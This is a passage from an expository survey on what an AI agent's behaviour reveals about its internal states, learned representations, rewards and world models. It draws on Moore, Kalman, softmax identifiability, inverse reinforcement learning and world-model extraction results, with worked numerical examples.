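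Even a complete description of a machine may not be enough to work out which state it started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another of Moore's theorems, which shows that a machine can have an experiment to distinguish any given pair of its states, but no single experiment that always identifies its starting state. Suppose states A, B and C all produce a left turn. A red light sends both A and C to a fourth state, D, and a blue light sends both A and B to C. If the agent starts in A and sees red, its later behaviour can't rule out that it started in C. If it sees blue, its later behaviour can't rule out that it started in B. This is an obstacle with people and animals, since nobody can return them to an earlier state. With an artificial agent, the analyst can often save a copy and show red to one copy and blue to the other.

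Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, extend the idea of equivalence to systems whose responses are numbers. They define a state as the responses to every query under consideration, so two configurations that respond identically count as one state. They then ask when a model that predicts some of these responses must also have captured the state. The answer depends on what they call the query ambiguity, the most that two states can differ overall when their responses to the predicted queries differ by at most $r$. If the model's worst prediction error is $\varepsilon$, the state can be reconstructed from the model's representation with an error no larger than the query ambiguity at $r = 2\varepsilon$.

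For example, suppose that an agent's state is a position $(x, y)$, with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and that a model predicts $x$ and $x + 0.1y$ to within 0.01. Two positions that fit the same predictions can differ by up to 0.02 in each of these quantities, and therefore by up to 0.4 in $y$. The model may therefore predict accurately but determine $y$ only roughly.

### Linear systems

The internal state of a linear system is a list of numbers $s_t$, and both its updates and its outputs are weighted sums:

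$$s_t = F s_{t-1} + G o_t, \qquad c_t = H s_t,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $c_t$ is the output, and $F$, $G$ and $H$ are fixed matrices. In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied when inputs and outputs determine such a system. Suppose two systems start from zero, always give the same outputs for the same inputs, and carry no more numbers than they need. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix $Q$ for which $s'_t = Q s_t$ at every step. Behaviour therefore determines the state up to an invertible change of axes. A system is minimal in this sense if observations can push its state in every direction and every difference in state eventually affects the output.

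Consider two agents that predict the next position of a moving target. One stores the target's last two positions, $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$, and predicts $2p_t - p_{t-1}$. The other stores the current position and the velocity, $v_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$, and predicts $p_t + v_t$. If the target moves from 3 to 5, the agents store (5, 3) and (5, 2), and both predict 7. Their predictions always match, so an analyst can't tell from behaviour whether an agent stores velocity as a separate number. But if the agent is linear and minimal, meaning that it stores as few numbers as this behaviour allows, the analyst can conclude that it stores two numbers and that some weighted sum of them gives the velocity.

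A change of axes also preserves the eigenvalues of $F$, because it replaces $F$ with $QFQ^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. These determine how quickly the system's memories fade. If some part of an agent's memory shrinks by 10% at each step, the same is true in every minimal linear system that behaves identically.

The assumption of linearity excludes many alternative representations. For example, an agent could store the cube of the velocity and take the cube root whenever it made a prediction. This would be another of Anderson's recodings, and the agent would behave identically, but its processes would no longer be weighted sums.

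### Networks with a softmax output

Most neural networks are not linear, but outputs also fix the vectors $f(x)$ up to an invertible matrix in the softmax networks described earlier, where output $y$ has a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, which leaves

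$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

A second network with the same probabilities has the same value on the left, so its own $f'$ and $g'$ must give the same value on the right. If the vectors have $M$ coordinates, take $M$ pairs of outputs and write the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ as the columns of a matrix $L$, and the corresponding differences for the second network as the columns of $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If $L$ and $L'$ are invertible, it follows that

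$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x),$$

with the same matrix for every input.

The proof also shows how an outsider could recover the vectors. Suppose an agent's vectors have two coordinates, and on some input it goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.1. Dividing the first two probabilities by the third and taking logs gives log 6 and log 3, or about 1.79 and 1.10. These two numbers are $f(x)$ up to an unknown change of axes. The coordinates could be 1.79 and 1.10 in one network and 1.45 and 0.35 in another, where the log ratio for left is their sum and the log ratio for right is their difference.

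For $L$ to be invertible, the network must have at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. Language models easily meet this condition. The smallest version of GPT-2, for instance, uses vectors of 768 coordinates to choose among about 50,000 tokens. Many game-playing agents have too few moves to meet it. If an agent has four moves and its last layer has 64 coordinates, its probabilities give only three independent log ratios, so at most three combinations of the 64 coordinates affect its next move. Its choice on that step carries no information about the rest.

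Roeder and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of separately trained networks are close to linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one network's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two networks' vectors exactly. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers resembled each other much more than three earlier layers did. The four models don't have identical outputs, so this was not a direct test of the theorem. In image networks, the similarity increased with network size and the amount of training data.

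The theorem covers only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. This is a serious gap for anyone studying features or world models, because the network may compute them in much earlier layers and pass on only the information required for the current choice.

### When two networks behave almost identically

In practice an analyst will never find a model with exactly the same probabilities as an agent, and a close match does not guarantee similar internal vectors. Nielsen and colleagues constructed networks with nearly identical outputs but unrelated vectors. In the first network, the vectors for inputs of each class form a cluster, and the output vector for that class points towards it. The second network has the same clusters in a different order, so classes that are neighbours in one network are far apart in the other.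 Lengthening the output vectors in both networks raises the probability each gives to an input's class, until both give that class almost all the probability.

As the length rises from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never exceeds 0.001. The networks still differ in which wrong answer they give the highest probability. This difference has little effect on the KL divergence, which weights each output by its probability.

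They also found reordered clusters in real networks trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one network and between the car and horse clusters in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is good evidence that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations, but weaker evidence that nearly identical behaviour doesn't, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is large.

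In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that a stricter comparison does give a guarantee: if the logit distance between the networks is small enough, their representations have a high canonical correlation. Logits are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. To calculate the distance, they shift each network's scores to average zero on every input, add up the squared differences between the networks over all outputs, average over inputs, and take the square root. Improbable outputs count as much as probable ones in this distance.

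KL divergence can stand in for logit distance only if no output is very improbable. If both networks give every output a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

If the KL divergence is 0.0001, the squared logit distance is at most about 0.07 for an agent that makes each of its moves at least 5% of the time. For a language model that gives some tokens a probability of one in a million, the limit is about 76,000, which is too large to be useful. The bound is therefore more useful for studying agents that often try different actions than for studying confident ones.

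With enough data, fitting a model to an agent's choices by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising the model's KL divergence from the agent. The fitted network may predict the agent's choices very well and still arrange its internal vectors differently from the agent's.

Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a "teacher" network to recognise 33 classes of bird from pictures, and to represent an attribute such as crest colour so that a linear probe could read it. They then trained "student" networks to copy the teacher's output probabilities, either by minimising KL divergence or by matching its logits. Students that minimised KL divergence identified the class correctly 93% of the time, compared with 91% for the teacher. But probes could read the attribute from their vectors only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and about 3% by chance. For students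 that matched logits, the probes succeeded 72% to 75% of the time. These students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the difference may come from how well each kind of training worked, rather than from what KL divergence is insensitive to.

Log probabilities are therefore much more useful to outsiders than samples. If an output has a probability of one in a million, an analyst who sees only the agent's choices would need many millions of them to estimate that output's logit, whereas a developer could supply the number.

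### Hidden layers and the size of the weights

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study what happens before the last layer by analysing one of the simplest networks with a hidden layer. It computes $h = W_1 x$ and then $\hat{y} = W_2 h$, so its behaviour depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity but not the output, as a change of axes does in Kalman's systems.

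These networks usually have more hidden units than they need, so their hidden activity can vary by much more than a change of axes without changing the output. The hidden layer can carry information about inputs that have no effect on the output, as long as the output weights for that information are zero or cancel it out. Braun and colleagues used a task about sorting items into a hierarchy and chose weights so that the hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly.

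Taking the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs gives a table of which inputs the network represents as similar. Rotating or reflecting the hidden vectors doesn't change this table. A representation is task-specific if the training data determine the table, and task-agnostic if the table depends on which of the many possible sets of weights the network has. The elephant representation is task-agnostic. In the task-specific representations of the same items, items close together in the hierarchy also had more similar hidden vectors.

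Task-specific representations arise if we require the weights to be small. Braun and colleagues prove that, among the networks that fit the training data as well as possible, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden vectors, up to a rotation or reflection. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can compute $\hat{y} = 4x$ with any two weights whose product is 4, such as 1 and 4 or 0.1 and 40. The sum of their squares is smallest when both are 2 or both are −2, so the hidden activity must be $2x$ or $-2x$.

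With more inputs, the same requirement removes everything irrelevant from the hidden layer. If the output of such a network depends on colour but not shape, its hidden units respond only to colour, whereas a task-agnostic network with the same outputs could also represent shape.

If we instead minimise the squared hidden activity over the training data plus the squared output weights, the table of similarities is still unique but generally different. In the one-unit example, if the squares of the training inputs add up to 4, the first weight becomes 1.41 instead of 2. The two requirements agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, after suitable scaling. An analyst using these results therefore has to know which quantity the training tended to minimise.

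A network may be economical because this makes it robust. Braun and colleagues show that when small random noise is added to the weights, the networks with the lowest expected error are exactly those that minimise hidden activity plus output weights. Adding noise to the inputs or selecting networks that perform well on new data does not have this effect, so both still allow task-agnostic representations.

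The theorems cover only linear networks, but an experiment with handwritten digits suggests that nonlinear networks can also behave the same way with different internal representations. A network with 1,024 hidden units, trained from small initial weights, learned a task-specific representation. The researchers then adjusted the network until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted label, although the output probabilities could change. The researchers could also make the representation task-agnostic without changing the outputs at all, for example by adding hidden units with no outgoing connections.

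### Which assumptions a trained network meets

Assumptions about architecture are the easiest to check. Developers often disclose that a language model ends in a softmax, and its vocabulary usually has many more tokens than its last layer has dimensions. The linear result then applies to that layer if the analyst can get accurate log probabilities. For an agent with only a handful of moves, the result applies to only a few directions in the layer.

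Every network that runs on a digital computer has a limit on its number of states, but the limit is usually far too high to help. A memory of 100 units, each holding a 16-bit number, can be in up to $2^{1600}$ states. The analyst might reasonably suspect that the agent uses only a few of them, but that is a guess about what the agent learned and doesn't follow from the size of its memory.

Minimality is the hardest assumption to defend. Training mainly favours correct outputs, and a network that counts to four gets the same score on the lights as one that tracks only even and odd. Many developers also penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards the economical solutions that Braun and colleagues describe. But small weights do not guarantee few states, and nobody has proved that the penalty gives a unique representation in large nonlinear networks. Minimality also depends on where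 the analyst observes the agent. A language model adapted to navigate mazes may still encode French grammar, but observing it in mazes will not reveal this.

For most trained agents, behaviour is better evidence that an internal distinction is present than that it is absent. Behaviour also doesn't determine how to interpret the distinction. The agent that responds to lights must have at least two internal states, but an analyst could describe them as two beliefs about where a reward is or as two goals.

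## Separating an agent's goals from its beliefs about the world

An agent's choices depend on its goals, its beliefs about the world and how it turns the two into an action. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

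Suppose an agent can open a box that may contain food, or walk away and get nothing. It assigns probability $q$ to finding food, values food at $w$, and follows the softmax rule with consistency $\beta$. The log of the odds that it opens the box is then $\beta q w$. If it opens the box 88% of the time, this product is about 2. With $\beta = 1$, the agent might be certain of finding food that it values at 2, or it might value food at 4 and expect to find it half the time. With $\beta = 2$, it might value food at 2 and expect to find it half the time. More trials would improve the estimate of the product but would never separate its three factors.

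To infer an agent's goals or beliefs, the analyst therefore has to assume something about the rest of the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes three related problems. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own method works out the world model from a policy and a goal.

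### Inferring goals from a known world

Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process. In each state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, but it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The analyst knows the transition probabilities and the policy, and tries to infer $r$.

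*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces a version of this question to Kalman in 1964. If an agent always takes the best action, we can infer very little about its rewards from its behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour. We can infer more from an agent that chooses with some randomness, because how often it takes each action shows how strongly it prefers that action.

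Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. Its best policy is the softmax rule with $\lambda = 1/\beta$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and it also makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

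$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The analyst knows everything on the right except $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ could take its place. Putting $v$ into the formula defines a reward for which $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. If $v$ is the value function for this reward, that expression is $Q$, and the softmax rule gives back $\pi$ because $v(s)$ is the same for every action. The function $v$ does satisfy the condition that defines the value function, because the action probabilities add up to 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, only one function can satisfy that condition, so $v$ must be the value function.

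Counting also shows that the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers, one for each action in each state. The policy gives only 20 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves 10 undetermined, one for each state.

For example, suppose an agent can be at home or at a shop. At each step it can stay or move, and it chooses at random in both places. The obvious explanation is that it doesn't care where it is. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, setting $v$ to 0 at home and 10 at the shop gives another explanation. With a constant added to make the numbers tidy, the rewards are 0 for staying at home, −9 for going to the shop, 1 for staying at the shop and 10 for leaving it. Going to the shop gives the agent 9 less now than staying at home, but puts it somewhere worth 10 more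 on the next step. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the two cancel and the agent again chooses at random.

### Changing the discount factor or the environment

$Q$ combines immediate reward with the value of future states. Cao and colleagues show that a second policy can separate the two if it comes from an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. The formula then gives two expressions for the same reward, and setting them equal produces linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

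In the example, reducing the discount factor to 0.5 is enough to distinguish the two sets of rewards. An indifferent agent would still choose at random. With the other set of rewards, the 10 that the shop adds is worth only 5 one step in advance, which no longer offsets the penalty of 9, so the agent would leave home only 1.8% of the time. A small change would be much less informative. At a discount factor of 0.89, the same agent would leave home 47.5% of the time, and the analyst would need roughly 1,600 choices to distinguish this from 50% with any confidence. Cao and colleagues note more generally that small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

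A known deadline can have the same effect as a change of discount factor. On its last step, an agent has no later choices to prepare for, so if the analyst knows the reward for finishing in each state, the agent's choice shows how its immediate rewards for different actions compare. The agent's earlier choices then help the analyst compare rewards across states. This works only if the agent can reach every state and different action sequences divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

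In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the analyst choose the environments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. Some of the ambiguity arises because shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change which actions are optimal, as with the slot-machine player's values. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They also include the constant reward in this category, because an agent with no preferences could do anything, including imitate an agent that has them. The rest is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards make the same actions optimal in the environments tried so far. They prove that an analyst who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small number of environments to remove it.

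The analyst usually can't remove all the ambiguity with real agents, but that may not matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat the data as narrowing the possible rewards to a set, and ask whether all the rewards in that set lead to the same answer to the analyst's question. Every reward in the family above predicts the same behaviour in the original environment, so the analyst can use any of them to make predictions there.

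The two explanations may predict different behaviour in another environment. If someone locks the shop door while the agent is inside, the indifferent agent still chooses at random between staying and trying to leave. The other agent gets 10 for the action of leaving and only 1 for staying, so it tries the door more than 99.9% of the time. But if it gets the 10 only when it reaches home, a failed attempt is worth the same as staying, and it chooses at random too. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards for transitions which differ only in this way have the same best policies in every environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. So whether a new environment can distinguish the two explanations depends on what the analyst allows rewards to be based on.

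### When the decision rule is unknown

All these results assume that the agent is trying to get more reward and that the analyst knows how it chooses. Without these assumptions, the reward is much harder to identify. An agent that maximises a reward $r$ behaves exactly like one that minimises $-r$, in every environment and with every discount factor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any policy is compatible with any reward if the decision rule is unrestricted. For example, an agent that saves its money might want to be rich and plan well, or want to be poor and plan very badly.

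Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, at least if simplicity means a short description. Turning a maximiser into a minimiser takes only a minus sign. An explanation that gives the agent a reward for doing whatever it does, and a rule of taking the most rewarding action, is also about as short as a description of the policy itself. An analyst therefore needs a substantive assumption about how the agent decides, which no amount of observed behaviour can replace.

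Analysts sometimes make such an assumption without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inverse reinforcement learning set the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward, and so treat the agent as if it cared only about the next step. An analyst who applied such a method to the random agent in the shop example would conclude that the agent is indifferent. A wrong decision rule can also produce a confident but mistaken answer when there is plenty of data.

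### Extracting a world model from choices

If we know what an agent is trying to do, its choices can show what it expects to happen. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that accept instructions and have a policy for each goal. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, but they do assume it is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to a certain number of steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment and chooses without randomness, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other.

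Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time, and the analyst wants to find this probability, $p$, from the robot's choices alone. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a number of pushes $n$, say 10, and a threshold $k$.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door 10 times, with the door opening at most $k$ times. Or it can turn right and then push the door 10 times, with the door opening more than $k$ times.
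3. Record only whether it turns left or right.
4. Repeat with larger values of $k$ until the robot switches from right to left.

The robot can't influence whether the door opens, and it has unlimited time to return to the door between pushes, so it can only bet on the more likely result. The door opens more than twice in 10 pushes with probability 0.62, so at $k=2$ a perfect agent turns right. It opens at most three times with probability 0.65, so at $k=3$ the agent turns left. The agent switches at $k^* = 3$, and dividing by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for the probability that a push opens the door. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome produces a complete table of transition probabilities.

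An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only when the two bets have similar chances of success. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the robot may choose a bet that is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then turn left at $k=2$, where the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, but not at $k=1$, where they are 0.15 and 0.85. The estimate would be 0.2 or 0.3.

The general error bound comes from the same reasoning. Let $X$ be the number of times the door opens in $n$ pushes. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ can switch at $k^*$ only if $X \ge k^*$ and $X \le k^*$ both have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, so $k^*$ can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality says that a result at least $t$ standard deviations above the average has a probability of at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the average. This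 limits $t^2$ to $1/(1-\delta)$. Since the standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, the error in the estimate $\hat p = k^*/n$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimated probability that the door opens is within 0.05 of the true value. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee with 900 pushes, as long as it maintains that rate on goals of this length. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the bound for 100 pushes would be 0.003, more than three times the probability. A capable agent can therefore be ignorant of rare accidents, and an analyst using this method wouldn't find out.

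The procedure depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. For such goals, the agent needs to know only which action makes the desired result most likely. It makes the same choice whether the best action works 90% of the time and the others 10%, or 60% and 40%. Its choices are even compatible with an environment in which every action has the same effect, since any choice would then be optimal.

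### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent bets on unbroken runs, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For the door, a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than on a single success, but would rather bet on a single success than on four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices alone put $p$ between 0.28 and 0.32.

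The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals involving up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still worked, which is encouraging because no real agent is competent at everything.

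But the agents in this experiment had explicit world models. Each planned with a table of estimated transition probabilities, which the procedure recovered from the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing world model, but it doesn't show that networks trained without one acquire one. It also suggests that the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. For the most experienced agents, asking about longer goals reduced the error to 0.031 but no further, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own tables. Richens and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that are competent according to their own world models, rather than in the real world. The procedure recovers those models with the same error bound.

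### What the procedure extracts

*General agents contain world models* proves that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Despite what the title can suggest, it doesn't prove that a part of the network stores these probabilities or that the agent uses them to plan, and Richens and colleagues are explicit about the second point. For each transition, the proof uses only about $n$ different goals, so the analyst would extract the same probability from a look-up table of the right first moves for those goals, although a table covering every possible goal would be impossibly large.

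The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly, and its choices would then give a poor estimate of that model. A probe of the network might still find the information.

Most importantly, the analyst has to know that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Suppose the robot's goal is instead to turn left. It turns left at every threshold, including $k = 0$, so an analyst using the procedure would conclude that the door never opens. Comparing the agent's success rate with the best possible rate would reveal this error, but the analyst can calculate the best possible rate only if they already know the environment.

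In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any agent that performs badly on some set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An analyst who assumes the agent is competent could then attribute the false model to it, when the agent is actually bad at planning.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Lu and colleagues also argue against expecting an agent to be equally competent at every goal. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on one task does only about half as well as possible on 70 such tasks in a row. They prove that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent that chooses actions from the current state alone will fall below that standard on some sufficiently long goal.

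Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. The agent bets on whether a result will occur exactly $r$ times or exactly $r+1$ times in $n$ attempts. A perfect agent prefers the larger number when $p$ is above $(r+1)/(n+1)$. With nine attempts, these choices compare $p$ with 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For transitions that pass, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\, p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}.$$

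In one of their comparisons, at $n = 100$, this gave a limit of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound from Richens and colleagues. The advantage holds for small failure rates and moderate $n$, because the last term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

A serious limitation of the certificate is that the analyst must already know a transition's true probability to decide whether it passes. The test is whether that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The method can therefore audit what an agent knows, but the analyst can't use it to learn about the world from the agent. It did identify useful knowledge in a maze with 625 cells. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

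*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always turned left or right on a coin toss would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would carry no information. The error bound is somewhat looser, at about 0.07 instead of 0.05 for the door with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1. Cifuentes also shows that it is enough to ask about goals the agent can meet in only two ways, such as the bets on unbroken runs.

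The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state of its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first move carefully and then wandering at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know the probability in question to choose the first move, but it never needs to know where it is. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether such an agent keeps track of hidden states. Cifuentes adds that an agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world if the goals concerned what it observes, and that the theorem might fail if the agent had to hurry.

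### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even a correct account of an agent's goals and its beliefs about its training environment may not predict what it will do elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues show why with the example of a medical AI. They assume grounding, meaning that the agent's world model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions in training. They also assume that the agent chooses whatever is best on average according to its model, and that the analyst can see how well each decision turned out.

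The agent chooses between treatments A and B for patients of five equally common types. Neither the agent nor the analyst can see a patient's type. Only types 1 and 4 have blood pressure in a certain range. A second drug puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. For each type, the table gives the result of A and then B, first without the second drug and then with it, according to two possible world models.

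| Type | In range without the drug | Recovers without the drug (A / B) | With the drug, model 1 (A / B) | With the drug, model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | no | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | no | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | 40% | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

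Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, and an agent with either one prescribes B. With the drug, an agent with model 1 still prescribes B, but an agent with model 2 switches to A. No record of an agent's decisions in training could show which model it has.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. B cures both types and A cures only one, which adds 20 percentage points to B's advantage in the whole population. The other 60% of patients never had blood pressure in this range during training, so the agent's model could predict anything for them, from A curing all of them and B none to the reverse. B's overall advantage in the agent's model therefore lies between −40 points, as in Model 2, and +80 points.

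Bellot and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. In a case like this one, where the treatments don't affect blood pressure, let $q$ be the share of patients who are already in range. An analyst can rule out A if

$$q \times (\text{recovery rate with B} - \text{recovery rate with A}) > 1 - q,$$

where both rates are for patients in range. Here the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, and the right side is 0.6. If 90% of patients had been in range, with the same recovery rates, the two sides would be 0.45 and 0.1, and the analyst could be sure that the agent would not prescribe A. The inequality is exact, so whenever it fails in both directions, there are two world models that fit all the behaviour and recommend different treatments.

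An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the analyst can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent is choosing between two treatments, but with ten treatments, an analyst might be able to rule out a dangerous one without knowing which of the other nine the agent would choose. That could be enough for safety.

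How much the analyst can predict also depends on what the agent and the analyst know about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure is different in a new hospital, the analyst can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did in training. The analyst can predict more if both know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients. For example, if 90% of them are in range, B's advantage for those patients must be at least −55 points in the agent's model, whereas without this information it could be −100. The analyst can narrow the range further by observing an agent that is also grounded in other environments, where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables.

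The calculation also assumes that the agent's goal is recovery as the analyst measures it. Training may have given the agent its own notion of health, which usually but not always agrees with recovery. If at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as healthy by the agent's standard, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −64 points. If the analyst knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the limit falls to −100, and the agent's past decisions provide no evidence about which treatment it would choose.

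### Beliefs about fairness and harm

People may also want to know whether an agent regards its own decisions as unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define both by comparing what happened with what would have happened under different circumstances. They call a decision fair to someone if, according to the agent's model, the result would have been just as good had that person belonged to a different group, such as a different sex.

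An analyst can learn almost nothing from behaviour about whether an agent considers its decision fair. If 70% of the people in one group do well after a decision, the agent could believe that none of them would have done well in the other group, or that all of them would. The fairness gap can therefore be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the percentage who do well, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers it roughly fair. Further assumptions about how group membership affects the result would narrow the range, but they would have to come from somewhere other than the agent's behaviour.

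Harm is somewhat easier to infer. A decision harms a patient if the patient would have done better under a default decision. If A is the default in the medical example without the second drug, B harms the patients who would have recovered with A but not with B. Their share can't be more than 40%, because A cures 40% of patients and B fails to cure 40%. It could be zero, if B cures everyone that A does. In both world models in the table, the true share is 20%, all of them type 3 patients. An agent could have a grounded model with a different share and still prescribe B to everyone.

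## Choosing candidate features and experiments that tell them apart

Testing whether an agent uses colour requires a candidate model that specifies how often an agent that uses colour would make each choice. The model needs a feature set, which lists what the agent can respond to, and a decision rule, which turns the features into a choice. If the agent learns during the experiment, the model also needs a learning rule. It also needs a noise term for how often the agent departs from its decision rule. Without a noise term, any slip would have probability zero, so a single slip would rule out an otherwise correct candidate.

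Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a model of this kind for AI shopping agents. They asked an agent to buy one of eight products, displayed in two rows of four in a mock online shop. The feature set was each product's row and column, price, average rating, number of reviews and any tags such as "Sponsored". The decision rule scored each product with a weighted sum of these features plus a constant for that product. The noise was a random amount added to each score, drawn from a distribution that makes the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule.

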